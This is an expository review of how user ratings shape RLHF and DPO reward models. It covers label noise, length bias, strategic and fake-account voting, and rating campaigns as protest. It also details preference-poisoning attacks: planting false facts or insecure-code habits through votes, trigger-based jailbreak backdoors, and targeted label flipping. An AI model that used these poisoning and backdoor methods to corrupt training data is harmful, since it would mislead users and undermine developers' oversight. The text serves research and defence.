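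The method also gives up some accuracy. If users are honest, the average reward falls short of the best possible by at most about:

c₁ · √(d/k) + c₂ · k · √(d/n)

The formula leaves out logarithms. c₁ is a constant, and c₂ also depends on how well the ratings cover the answers the best model would give.

The first term is the loss from using the median instead of the mean, and it gets smaller as users are added. But the proof treats the median taste as approaching the mean taste, which is true only if tastes are spread fairly evenly around the mean. Suppose 60 users mildly dislike warmth, with a weight of −1, and 40 love it, with a weight of 3. The mean is 0.6, so a warm assistant gives the higher average reward. The median is −1, so the algorithm makes the assistant cold. The result would be the same with a thousand times as many users if the mix of tastes stayed the same.

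The second term grows with k, so it is a bigger problem for a company with many users. If the number of users doubles, the company needs four times as many ratings from each of them to keep the term constant. With 1,000 users, k/√n falls to 1 only when each has given a million ratings. This is an upper limit on the error, and the real error may be much smaller, but the limit includes the factor k even if all users want exactly the same thing.

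The method therefore suits a small panel of paid raters better than the public. A typical user rates too few answers to estimate d separate weights. Users also write their own prompts and choose which answers to rate, while the model assumes that the company sets the pairs. The company would have to keep each person's ratings linked. Real features aren't independent, since more detail usually makes an answer longer. The theorems also assume that rewards are simple weighted sums, but the reward models used for AI assistants don't compute them that way.

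Fake accounts break the assumption of one report per person. In the warmth example, the user who wants 6 could, without exaggerating, open four more accounts and report 6 from all five. The nine reports would be 2, 3, 3, 4, 6, 6, 6, 6 and 6, and the median would rise from 3 to 6.

### Paying for honest ratings, or weighting them

Some researchers use payments to make honesty worthwhile. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite several such designs, which often extend the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, in which each participant pays for the loss their report causes others. In the example with warmth and detail, user 1's false votes reduced user 2's reward by 0.5. User 1 would have to pay that amount, leaving 0.25 of the 0.75 they got from answer B. They would have done better by voting honestly, which would have left them with 0.5 and nothing to pay.

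Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical, and payments would be especially impractical for AI assistants. Few people would agree to be charged for pressing thumbs-down when they could skip the rating. The company would also have to convert satisfaction with an answer into money. Paying everyone a small sum per rating instead would give careless users a reason to click more often. The payment has to depend on how a user's votes affect other people, and a propagandist with a large budget might be glad to pay it.

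Another approach is to give more weight to users who have been accurate. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe a method by Hao and Duan in which people rate one after another. The system gradually identifies the most accurate rater and adjusts everyone's weight to give them an incentive to be honest. The method requires no payments, but it depends on users caring about their future influence. Someone who rates twice a year has little influence to lose, and a user with a bad record can open a new account. Measuring accuracy also requires a correct answer, which exists in arithmetic. On matters of taste, the method could take influence away from honest people who disagree with the majority.

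Hao and Duan assume that raters want to change the estimated rewards, whereas Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that raters want to change what the trained model does. The second assumption is closer to a real campaign, because users who want fewer refusals care about getting answers and never see the reward model.

More recent theory covers unreliable raters whatever their motives. In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) study a system that receives a vote from each of M sources in each of K rounds. They assume a limit, ω, on how far each source's voting probabilities can stray from the ideal over all rounds combined. Their method's total loss grows roughly as √(K/M) + ω, and they prove that no method can do substantially better. Treating all votes as accurate can make the loss grow as fast as ω√K. With 10,000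 rounds, 100 sources and ω = 10, these formulas give about 20 and 1,000, ignoring constants.

The limit on total error is unlikely to hold during a persistent campaign. If a group of users shifted their voting probabilities by 0.1 in every round, each user's total error would reach 1,000 over the 10,000 rounds, and the guaranteed loss would keep growing as long as the campaign continued. The theory also requires every source to vote in every round, which anonymous users don't do.

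### Coordinated rating as protest

Not everyone would regard a rating campaign as an attack. Researchers use the term "data strike" for users withholding their data to put pressure on a company, and "algorithmic collective action" for a group coordinating the data it supplies to change what an algorithm does. The case for such tactics is that companies depend on users' data but can change a product without asking them. Dissatisfied users can leave, but this is hard for people who have built their work or habits around one model. Lai cites research on other platforms that found protest more likely when companies acted unilaterally, gave users few real ways to object and were hard to leave. In the #keep4o posts, Lai found that removing users' choice helped turn individual complaints into a collective protest about rights.

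A group of protesting users could have more influence through ratings than its size suggests, because most users don't rate answers. Suppose an assistant has 10 million users and 2% of them rate an answer each week. If 21,000 protesters, about the number who signed the GPT-4o petition, each cast one vote that week, they would make up 0.2% of users but cast nearly 10% of the votes.

Users who want to protest could do so honestly by not rating at all, which would deprive the company of data without misleading it. A strike by heavy users would hurt the company most, since they rate more often. Protesters could also agree to rate every answer and press thumbs-down whenever they really disliked one. Their views would be overrepresented in the data, but each rating would be honest. A protester who presses thumbs-down on a good answer is rating strategically, even if the cause is good.

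The main objection to false ratings is that much of the harm falls on other users, who haven't agreed to the protest and probably don't know about it. If false votes make the next model less accurate, someone who asks it about a medicine gets a worse answer because of a dispute they have no part in. Defenders can compare this to a rail strike, which also harms passengers, but those passengers know that the trains aren't running and can make other plans, and normal service returns when the strike ends. Users can't see that false votes have affected an answer, and the effect lasts until the company retrains or replaces the model. False ratings also work only until the company notices and removes them, whereas a rail strike works because everyone knows about it.

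This objection applies much less to withholding ratings or to coordinated honest votes, so those are easier to defend. Open protest brought GPT-4o back for paying users within days in August 2025 but didn't prevent the model's retirement six months later. Some protesters may conclude that they need a stronger tactic, although nothing OpenAI said about the retirement suggests that more thumbs-downs would have changed the decision.

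## How wrong ratings change a reward model

A reward model learns from how often people chose one answer over another, so wrong ratings do their damage by changing those proportions. Suppose a share p of users would prefer answer A to answer B if they read both. Suppose also that each vote has the same chance, e, of coming out as the reverse of what the rater really prefers. This chance is the flip rate. A then collects correct votes from people who prefer it and mistaken votes from people who prefer B:

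observed share for A = (1 − e) · p + e · (1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e) · p

*Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) describes a standard random noise model in which each preference label is flipped with a fixed probability. Suppose 80% of users prefer A. If 20% of users click at random, half of their clicks match their real preference, so the flip rate is 0.1. A gets 10% of all votes from the random clickers and 64% from everyone else, for a total of 74%. If that 20% always vote against their own preference instead, the flip rate is 0.2 and A gets 68%.

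Answer A wins in both cases, but by a smaller margin. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap between the answers is the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's votes to B's, so it shrinks too.

| Raters | Flip rate | Votes for A | Learned reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 0 | 80% | 1.39 |
| 20% click at random | 0.1 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 20% always vote the wrong way | 0.2 | 68% | 0.75 |

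A smaller gap changes the assistant because preference tuning balances the reward against a penalty for differing from the frozen copy. Suppose the frozen copy gives A and B equally often, and the penalty's strength β is 0.5. The fully tuned assistant would choose A over B 94% of the time with honest votes, 89% with the random clickers, and 82% with the contrary voters.

The company can't fully correct this by lowering β, because the gaps don't all shrink in the same proportion. The widest gaps shrink most. If 60% of users prefer A, a flip rate of 0.1 lowers the gap from 0.41 to 0.32. If 99% prefer A, the same flip rate lowers it from 4.6 to 2.1. No gap can be wider than about 2.2 at this flip rate, because even an answer that everyone rejects gets 10% of the votes. As a result, the reward model scores an answer that everyone considers dangerous as if a small minority liked it.

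### Making up for random errors with more votes

Subtracting one half from both sides of the formula gives:

observed share − 1/2 = (1 − 2e) · (p − 1/2)

A's lead over an even split shrinks by the factor 1 − 2e, and chance variation in a share based on n votes shrinks roughly as 1/√n. The company therefore needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many votes to keep the lead equally clear. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound that implies the same growth. The error of a noise-corrected version of DPO is at most of the order of √(d/n) / (1 − 2e), where d is the number of parameters being tuned.

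At a flip rate of 0.1, a company needs 156 votes to learn as much as it would from 100 clean ones. At 0.2 it needs 278, and at 0.4 it needs 2,500. At 0.5 the votes contain no information, and above 0.5 more votes make the reward model more likely to rank the wrong answer higher.

Careless votes are also worse than no votes. Suppose 20% of users click at random. If the company could remove their votes, it would need to collect 125 votes to get 100 honest ones. If it can't tell which votes are random, it needs 156 to learn as much as it would from 100 honest votes. A popular assistant can easily collect the extra votes on common questions.

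### When false votes outnumber honest ones

More data doesn't help if the errors are coordinated and the topic is rare. Suppose only 40 honest users have compared two answers about an obscure medicine, and 32 of them chose the better one. A group then casts 60 false votes for the worse answer. The worse answer now leads by 68 votes to 32, and the reward gap changes from 1.39 in favour of the better answer to 0.75 in favour of the worse. A hundred times as many votes in the same proportions would give the same result.

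The group needed only 25 of its 60 false votes to overturn the honest lead of 32 to 8. On a topic with 10,000 honest votes and the same 80% majority, it would have needed just over 6,000. An attacker therefore has good reason to choose a subject that few people ask about.

Even a large collection of ratings can have few on some subjects. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a French government website where the public compares AI models. By February 2026 the site had collected over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes, but the paper's count by language lists only 259 prompts in Latin. Latin answers therefore probably have no more than a few hundred honest votes, which a small group could outvote.

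The example assumes the reward model learns about the medicine only from those 100 votes. In practice, it also generalises from votes on other subjects. Honest votes on similar medicines could protect the better answer, but the false votes could also make answers about those medicines worse.

Software can't escape the problem just by learning whom to trust. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, study a system that learns rewards for simulated robots from several raters. It gives rater k a trust value α_k, which is positive for a reliable rater and negative for one who votes the wrong way:

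P(rater k prefers A to B) = σ(α_k · (r(A) − r(B)))

If every trust value and every reward changes sign, all these probabilities stay the same. In the medicine example, the votes are equally consistent with 40 honest users and 60 liars or with 60 honest users and 40 liars. Hosseini and colleagues therefore have to assume that reliable raters outnumber adversarial ones. A company could avoid this assumption by using outside evidence, such as a doctor's opinion on which answer is right.

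### Always choosing the first or the longer answer

Errors can also favor one answer without any coordination among users. Suppose half of all users pick whichever answer comes first and the other half judge fairly, with 80% of them preferring A. A gets 90% of the votes if it always comes first, but loses with 40% if it always comes second.

Showing the answers in random order solves this. A comes first half the time, so it gets 65% of the votes overall and wins. Users who always pick the first answer now have the same effect as users who click at random. This is why Chi and colleagues randomised the order of completions in Copilot Arena.

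The remaining noise can still mean that a company needs many more votes. On the most pessimistic reading of Copilot Arena's votes, 72% came from people who always accept the top completion. Even with random ordering, an 80% preference among the other voters would then appear as 58% of all votes, and the company would need about 13 times as many votes to measure that preference with the same precision.

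*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) takes a stricter approach and keeps only the Copilot Arena votes for the second completion. This removes everyone who always presses Tab to accept the top completion, but it also discards most of the votes, including careful ones.

Random ordering does not correct for a habit of choosing the longer answer, because an answer's length doesn't depend on its position on the screen. Suppose 60% of users would prefer the shorter answer after reading both, but 20% of users pick the longer one without reading. The shorter answer gets 48% of the votes (60% of the remaining 80%) and loses. Collecting more votes from the same population makes the reward model more likely to rank the longer answer higher. If users do this on every topic, the reward model can also learn a general rule that longer answers are better.

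*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines human preference data in which chosen answers are only slightly longer than rejected ones. But RLHF can greatly amplify a small length bias in preference data, according to earlier research cited in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). An assistant can lengthen almost any answer, so it can easily earn even a small reward for length.

Some people want longer answers, so removing length bias from a reward model can also remove real preferences. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two methods that weakened the link between length and reward. Both lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on questions where people preferred the longer answer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found length-related biases in every reward model it tested. Some models trained on data selected to prevent a bias toward long answers had the opposite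 bias, and scored short wrong answers above correct ones.

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, compared random errors with errors that lean in one direction. They used DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's HH dataset, a collection of human choices between answers. They reversed some of the labels, either at random or to favor shorter answers. They then measured how often the model ranked test pairs correctly, where guessing would score 50%.

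| Reversed labels | None | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 63.3% | 62.3% | 62.9% | 58.5% | 57.0% |
| According to length | 63.3% | 51.7% | 54.3% | 54.3% | 52.0% |

Reversing 10% of labels according to length did more harm than reversing 40% at random. The errors were simulated, and real users who favour one length would probably be less consistent.

### Experiments with random flips

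In most measurements of preference noise, as in Cho and colleagues' experiment, researchers reverse some of the labels in an existing dataset, so the added errors are simulated even if people made the original choices.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, reversed 20% or 40% of labels at random. For DPO, they compared the tuned model's answers with the same model's answers before preference tuning. For reward models, they generated 20 answers to each prompt with the untuned model, selected the one the reward model scored highest, and compared it with the untuned model's default answer. GPT-5 judged which answer was better. The table shows how often the tuned model's or selected answer won on the HH dataset, where 50% would mean no improvement.

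| Model and method | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, reward model | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, DPO | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, reward model | 63.4% | 55.5% | 43.9% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, DPO | 75.4% | 68.2% | 58.2% |

The larger Llama model did only slightly worse with 20% of the ratings flipped, especially when a reward model chose among its answers. For the smaller Qwen model, the reward model trained with 40% of the ratings flipped picked answers that lost to the default more often than they beat it.

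*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) also reports that moderate noise had only a mild effect on a reward model, in this case one with 8 billion parameters. The model's accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, was 84.3% with the original labels and 80.4% with 25% random noise. When trained entirely on random labels, it scored 53.2%, close to guessing.

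These datasets contained errors before researchers added more. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that 20% to 40% of the pairs in real preference datasets are noisy. If 20% of the original labels are wrong and researchers reverse 40% of all labels at random, some of the reversals correct old mistakes, and 44% of the labels end up wrong (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4). Random labels would be wrong about 50% of the time, so the 40% column may describe data with almost no information left.

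Estimates of the original error rate are uncertain because a disputed label isn't necessarily wrong. *PLC-DPO* (2026) found that an independent reward model disagreed with 22.9% of the labels in a sample from UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset in which GPT-4 rated the answers, but either the model or the labels could have been wrong. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that UltraFeedback also had a scoring bug that nobody noticed until months after its release. Correcting the bug changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples.

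Wu's experiment shows that such errors are easy to miss. Wu trained two reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on about 161,000 pairs from the HH dataset after reversing up to half of the labels at random. The average reward gap halved at a flip rate of about 16% for the smaller model and 33% for the larger. For pairs with an 80% majority, the flip-rate formula predicts that the gap halves at about 22%, which is between the two measured values.

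But at a flip rate of 10%, the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Accuracy depends on which answer scores higher, and random errors in fewer than half of the ratings don't change which answer gets more votes on average. A company that tests only accuracy could therefore overlook a large loss of signal.

Random noise also weakened what the reward model learned about quality, and length then counted for more in its scores. The correlation between an answer's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them reversed. Careless users could therefore strengthen a length bias even if they pay no attention to length.

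The latest results suggest that training can tolerate randomly flipped labels if the method allows for them. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested a modified form of DPO on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Even with 30% of the labels reversed, the modified method produced answers that a separate reward model scored above those from ordinary DPO, trained on the original labels, in 55.1% of comparisons. This is good evidence about random flips, but users' mistakes may follow patterns that the modification doesn't handle.

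### Errors on close calls

People probably make more mistakes when two answers are similar in quality. Wu tested the effect of such mistakes by reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps, and separately on the 30% with the largest. Reversing the close pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal. The smaller reward model then chose differently from its uncorrupted version on 40% of test pairs, close to the 44% it reached when half of all labels were reversed at random. Reversing the pairs with the largest gaps changed its choice on only 23%.

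Experiments that spread errors evenly across pairs may therefore underestimate the harm from ordinary carelessness. A mistake on a close pair does little harm by itself, since the two answers are almost equally good, but much of what reward models learn seems to come from these pairs.

Wu also studied how firmly people hold such preferences. Fifty paid participants each chose between pairs of AI answers and explained some of their choices. Four times, the page showed them the answer they had rejected, labelled as their choice. They missed 91% of these swaps, and many justified the swapped answer with details taken from it. One participant had picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, the participant praised the other answer's "specific and accurate information", although it contained factual errors.

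The participants were real people, but Wu introduced the swaps, so 91% is not an estimate of how many ratings are wrong. The same participants agreed with the original HH labels only 56.1% of the time. Some of that disagreement is surely sincere, but the low agreement still suggests that many votes on similar answers could easily have gone the other way, even among people paid to read them.

### A few well-chosen flips

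An attacker who can choose which labels to reverse needs to reverse far fewer. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on about 102,000 safety preference pairs, such as pairs in which one answer refuses a harmful request. They reversed between 0.5% and 5% of the labels, using three methods to choose which ones.

One method picked pairs at random, and another used the reward model's own scores for the two answers. The third used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. Shi and colleagues found 32 features related to safety and reversed the pairs in which the chosen answer showed these features most strongly compared with the rejected one. They then trained new reward models on the altered data. The table gives RewardBench scores for the smaller model, which has about 1 billion parameters.

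| How they chose the pairs | Safety, 0.5% flipped | Safety, 5% flipped | Chat, 0.5% flipped | Chat, 5% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 93.2 | 92.8 | 91.9 | 84.1 |
| By reward scores | 89.9 | 77.7 | 88.8 | 57.5 |
| By safety features | 83.1 | 71.8 | 89.1 | 91.3 |

With no labels flipped, the model scored 92.3 on safety and 89.4 on ordinary chat. Flipping labels at random hardly changed its safety score, but flipping about 500 labels chosen by safety features lowered it by nine points. Flipping 5% of the labels this way, or about 5,100, lowered the safety score by more than 20 points and left the chat score slightly higher than before. The pattern was the same in the model with 3 billion parameters, whose safety score fell from 94.9 to 75.1 when Shi and colleagues flipped 5% of labels by safety features, but only to 93.9 when they chose the labels at random.

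A company that checked only ordinary chat would have missed the attack based on safety features, but it would easily have noticed the attack based on reward scores, which damaged both abilities. Random flips at 5% also lowered the chat score by about five points in both models. Some of that drop may be chance, because the smaller model's chat score rose by 2.5 points at 0.5%.

SAFER simulated the rating errors, and its attacker could search the dataset for the most important pairs and reverse other people's votes, which users can't do. But users choose what they ask about. Someone who sends many harmful requests and votes against every refusal would produce pairs much like the ones reversed in SAFER, without a sparse autoencoder. The experiment also didn't test whether an assistant tuned with the reward model would behave dangerously.

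### Feedback from real users

Evidence from real users is scarcer and harder to interpret, because nobody knows which of their ratings are wrong. For BlenderBot 3, a model trained on users' votes predicted crowdworkers' verdicts less accurately than one trained on crowdworkers' own labels, even though there were about four times as many votes. By the 1/(1 − 2e)² rule, four times the data should make up for random flips in up to 25% of votes. Either users' votes were noisier than that or, more plausibly, users and crowdworkers disagreed in consistent ways that extra votes couldn't average out.

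In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied implicit feedback in two public collections of conversations. People in WildChat used GPT models for free in exchange for sharing their chats, while most people in LMSYS-Chat-1M were trying out models on a comparison site. The researchers used a language model to find remarks that praised or criticised the previous answer. When they checked it against 108 conversations they had labelled by hand, 61% of the messages it flagged were feedback, and it found only 36% of all the feedback.

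Liu and colleagues then used KTO, which learns from single votes, to make praised answers more likely and criticised ones less likely. They tested two models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions written by researchers, and on 500 longer, harder questions from WildBench.

| Model and test | Before training | Trained on LMSYS feedback | Trained on WildChat feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, MT-Bench | 6.09 | 6.09 | 6.15 |
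| Vicuna-7B, WildBench | 26.0 | 21.3 | 24.3 |
| Mistral-7B, MT-Bench | 3.09 | 3.88 | 5.08 |
| Mistral-7B, WildBench | −19.0 | −18.8 | 11.7 |

Vicuna gained almost nothing on the short questions and got worse on the hard ones. Mistral, which started with much lower scores, improved a lot with feedback from WildChat. But training it to imitate a stronger model's answers to randomly chosen WildChat prompts raised its WildBench score to 56.2. Real feedback contained some useful information, though much less than the researchers could get by other means.

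Part of the trouble was that users often praised a model for answering inappropriate requests it should have refused. Liu and colleagues found this when they read the prompts that led to praise, which were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen prompts and, in LMSYS, also of lower quality. Many of the LMSYS users were trying to "jailbreak" the model (get past its safety rules) and used praise to encourage it to go further. Training on such praise makes a model more likely to give unsafe answers, and collecting more conversations from the same kind of user wouldn't cancel out the errors, because they are all in the same direction.

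Complaints were not similarly skewed against refusals. Refusals made up less than 3% of answers in both collections and were about as common among criticised answers as among randomly chosen ones. Most criticism was of answers that hadn't given users what they wanted, which is the kind of complaint a company would hope to learn from.

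## Planting facts and habits in a model through ratings alone

Hilel and colleagues, who extended their 2025 paper for the ICLR conference in 2026, showed that a user who only writes prompts and presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down can plant a false claim or a bad habit in a model. The model may then repeat it to people who never saw the attacker's prompts. The assistant writes the answers, so votes can only make its existing answers more or less likely, but this limit protects the model less than it seems to.

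### How votes can add something new

The attacker first needs the model to give the false answer, so they write a prompt that makes the true and false answers about equally likely. They then upvote the false answers and downvote the true ones. If the company trains on these votes, the false answer becomes more likely. Some of this change carries over to ordinary users' questions, because they concern the same subject as the attacker's artificial prompt and the model answers both with the same parameters.

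A simplified calculation shows why the two answers should be about equally likely. Suppose the model gives the false answer with probability p and otherwise gives the true one. In n attempts, the attacker can upvote about n · p false answers and downvote about n · (1 − p) true ones. At the start of KTO training, each upvote raises the log-odds of the false answer, log(p / (1 − p)), by an amount proportional to 1 − p, and each downvote raises them by an amount proportional to p. The total effect is proportional to:

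n · p · (1 − p) + n · (1 − p) · p = 2n · p · (1 − p)

The effect of the attacker's ratings is largest when p, the probability that the model gives the false answer, is 0.5. It is about 25 times smaller at p = 0.01, because the attacker rarely gets a false answer to reward, and at p = 0.99, because the model already gives the false answer almost every time and training can change little.

GPT-5 gave the false answer to such prompts 43% of the time, and the much smaller Qwen 2.5-7B and Zephyr-7B did so 47% and 68% of the time. Hilel and colleagues didn't train GPT-5 on any votes, so their test shows only that a strong model will produce the false answers the attack needs.

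Some attacks don't require users to rate anything. In *The Dark Side of Human Feedback*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024) studied malicious users who supply only prompts, which the company then uses for training with its own reward model. One of their methods looks for prompts that draw out toxic answers that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. When such prompts made up 1% of the data, the trained model's toxicity was up to twice as high when a prompt contained a trigger word.

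### Teaching a model about an imaginary animal

Hilel and colleagues ran their main experiments on Zephyr-7B, an openly available model with 7 billion parameters. In one, they tried to train it to state that an invented animal called a "wag" lives in the African jungle. They tuned the model with KTO on 2,000 examples, of which 200 came from the simulated attacker. The other 1,800 came from UltraFeedback, whose answers GPT-4 had rated, and stood in for feedback from honest users. A program assembled the dataset and assigned the attacker's votes, so none of the ratings came from people using a real product.

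The researchers then asked the model to choose between a statement that treated the animal as real and one that didn't. In one version of the attack, the training prompts contained only the attacker's artificial instruction. In another, the attacker also added the ordinary question that later users would ask. For comparison, the researchers tested an attacker who could write questions and false answers directly into the training data.

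| What the attacker could do | How often the model chose the false claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing (before the attack) | 5% |
| Write prompts and vote | 51% |
| Write prompts that include the ordinary question, and vote | 65% |
| Write the training examples | 97% |

A model choosing at random between two statements would pick the false one half the time, so the 51% could mean that the attack had only erased the model's preference for the true statement. The 65% is better evidence that the model had learned to favour the false one.

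Adding the ordinary question probably helped because it made the training prompts more like the test prompts. The model's score on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge and reasoning, was 63.2% before training and stayed around 60% afterward, so a company that checked only general ability would probably not notice the attack.

The same method worked with fake financial news, such as a report that the S&P 500 share index had fallen 9% in a day. The model chose the false headlines 34% of the time before the attack, so it was easier to mislead about this news than about wags. With 200 poisoned examples out of 2,000, the rate rose to 80.7%. Hilel and colleagues report 86.7% on their conference poster.

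Another experiment taught the model to write Python programs that don't check a website's security certificate, which can let an attacker intercept the data. After training, the model chose the insecure program in 53% of two-way questions. This is again close to chance, so how much it means depends on how often the model did so before training. The programs the model wrote itself are more worrying, because 60% of them contained the flaw.

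Some details differ between versions of the paper. The earlier version gives the starting rate for the imaginary animal as 0.05% in one place and 5% in another, while the later one uses 5%. The earlier version gives the share of poisoned data behind the 53% result for insecure code as 40%, while the later one gives it as 10%. These differences affect estimates of how many votes an attacker would need, but both versions report that the attack can change the model's choices.

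### Choosing a false answer and giving one

People usually ask an assistant open questions, such as what a wag is, rather than asking it to choose between two prepared statements. When Hilel and colleagues tested the model with open questions, the attack on facts mostly failed. They tried training sets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 examples with 10%, 30% or 40% poisoned (up to 2,000 poisoned examples), and the model answered questions about the invented animals and the fake news much as it had before. They got false answers in 16% of cases only after raising the total to 10,000 examples and poisoning half of them. The poster's figures for large amounts of data are lower, at 11% for the animals and 8% for the news.

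The attacker who could write training examples did far better. After training on 2,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned, Zephyr gave the false answer to 93% of open questions, so it can learn a new "fact" from a few hundred examples. The voting attacker's difficulty is getting the model to apply what it learned from artificial prompts to ordinary questions.

Habits seem easier to plant than facts. After training with 200 poisoned examples, the model wrote the insecure code in 60% of its programs, but the same number of examples left its open answers about wags unchanged. Hilel and colleagues suggest that the attack works better when it strengthens something the model can already do than when it introduces a new concept. Zephyr could already write a program without the security check, so the votes only had to make it do so more often. If this holds more generally, a company should worry more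 about votes for biased product advice or careless code than about votes for claims about invented animals.

The attack can also work with DPO, though in one test it was much weaker than with KTO. When Hilel and colleagues repeated the animal experiment with DPO, they reported an effect of 11% on two-way questions and 5% on open ones. They call these effects comparable to KTO's, but 11% is far below the 51% and 65% they got with KTO.

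*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found a similar gap between preferring an answer and writing it. Its attacker poisoned 10% of the pairs in a DPO dataset to make models express negative views of AI whenever the subject came up. The tuned models preferred the attacker's answer in nearly all the poisoned training pairs, but this preference only partly carried over to their responses to new prompts. One likely reason is that DPO rewards a model for widening the gap between the chosen and rejected answers. A model can do this by cutting the probability of the rejected answer from 20% to 2% while leaving the chosen one at 1%, so users will still rarely see the chosen answer.

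### Attackers who can edit the training data

Most earlier research assumed a much more powerful attacker. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) added a secret trigger to some prompts in a preference dataset and labelled harmful answers to them as the better ones. This creates a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains the trigger. With 5% of the data poisoned, a 13-billion-parameter model offered to make an identity card with false details when the request included the trigger.

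In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model praise or criticise a chosen company or group, such as Coca Cola or refugees, without any trigger. They added 2,000 poisoned pairs to 44,000 pairs from the HH dataset. The resulting reward model scored the attacker's answer above the one people had originally chosen in 88% of cases on average, up from 22%. They then generated 32 answers to each prompt and trained the language model on the one the reward model scored highest. In most experiments, a single round of this at least doubled how often the model wrote what the attacker wanted.

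The poisoned answers in *Best-of-Venom* closely resembled the originals, so filtering was ineffective. Training the reward model and the language model on separate data did weaken the attack.

In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) compared 22 models after poisoning 3% of the HH dataset. The attack was designed to make each model mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration whenever a prompt ended with a certain short question. Averaged over the four subjects, the rate of such mentions rose by less than 1 percentage point in one 9-billion-parameter model and by 82 points in a 14-billion-parameter model. Larger models weren't reliably safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the increase was 31 points at 7 billion parameters, 78 at 14 billion and 54 at 32 billion.

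*DPOison-VL* (2026) attacked models that answer questions about images. With 8% of the preference pairs poisoned, a 2-billion-parameter model gave the attacker's answer about 80% of the time on one task. The effect persisted through further training passes over the same data.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, studied an attacker who can only reverse labels in a DPO dataset. They assume a simple log-linear model, in which an answer's log-probability is a weighted sum of its features, apart from a constant for each prompt. Let ψ be the difference between the features of the chosen and rejected answers, and m the margin by which the model in training favours the chosen answer more than the frozen copy does. The gradient, which determines how training changes the weights, is:

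original label: −β · (1 − σ(β · m)) · ψ

reversed label: β · σ(β · m) · ψ

The two differ by β · ψ, which stays the same throughout training. An attacker can therefore add up the effects of different reversals in advance and look for the smallest set that produces the desired change. Yang and colleagues also derive conditions under which no set of K reversals can succeed, which a defender could use to check how vulnerable a dataset is.

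Ordinary users can't do most of this because they can't rewrite stored answers or reverse other people's votes. These experiments are more relevant to a company that downloads a public preference dataset or hires a dishonest data supplier. They also show how much damage poisoned preferences can do once they are in the data, and Hilel and colleagues showed that users can add some of them through rating buttons.

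### Share or number?

One person could cast 200 votes in a few days. In Hilel and colleagues' experiment, those votes made up 10% of the training data, but among a million votes they would be 0.02%. An attacker would have to add about 110,000 false votes to a million honest ones to reach 10%. Whether one determined user is a serious threat depends on whether an attack requires a certain share of the data or only a certain number of examples.

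Hilel and colleagues argue that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. In the earlier version of their paper, 1,000 poisoned examples of fake news had a success rate of 85% when mixed with 2,000 clean examples and 73% when mixed with 10,000. Five times as much clean data lowered success by only 12 percentage points. The later version attributes the 73% to 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones. If that is correct, the attack needs only a tenth as many poisoned examples as the earlier version implied to reach that rate. Both success rates come from questions with two answer choices, which the model got wrong 34% of the time before any attack.

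The best evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters, rather than their share of the data, comes from other stages of training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and tried to plant a backdoor that would make them write gibberish after a trigger. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

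Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they used supervised fine-tuning to teach a model to obey harmful requests that included a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. But they didn't test preference tuning or show that a backdoor from pretraining would survive the safety training a company gives a model before release. When they continued pretraining a poisoned model on clean text, its backdoor slowly weakened.

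Other results suggest that an attack's success depends on the share of the data that is poisoned, rather than the number of poisoned examples. According to *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), Rando and Tramèr's backdoor failed when less than about 5% of the preference data was poisoned. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Rando and Tramèr thought the amount their attack needed might be impractical. In *PoisonBench*, Fu and colleagues found that the effect of an attack grew steadily with the logarithm of the poisoned share. But they altered pairs within datasets of fixed size, so the share and the number of poisoned pairs rose together, and their experiment can't show which was responsible.

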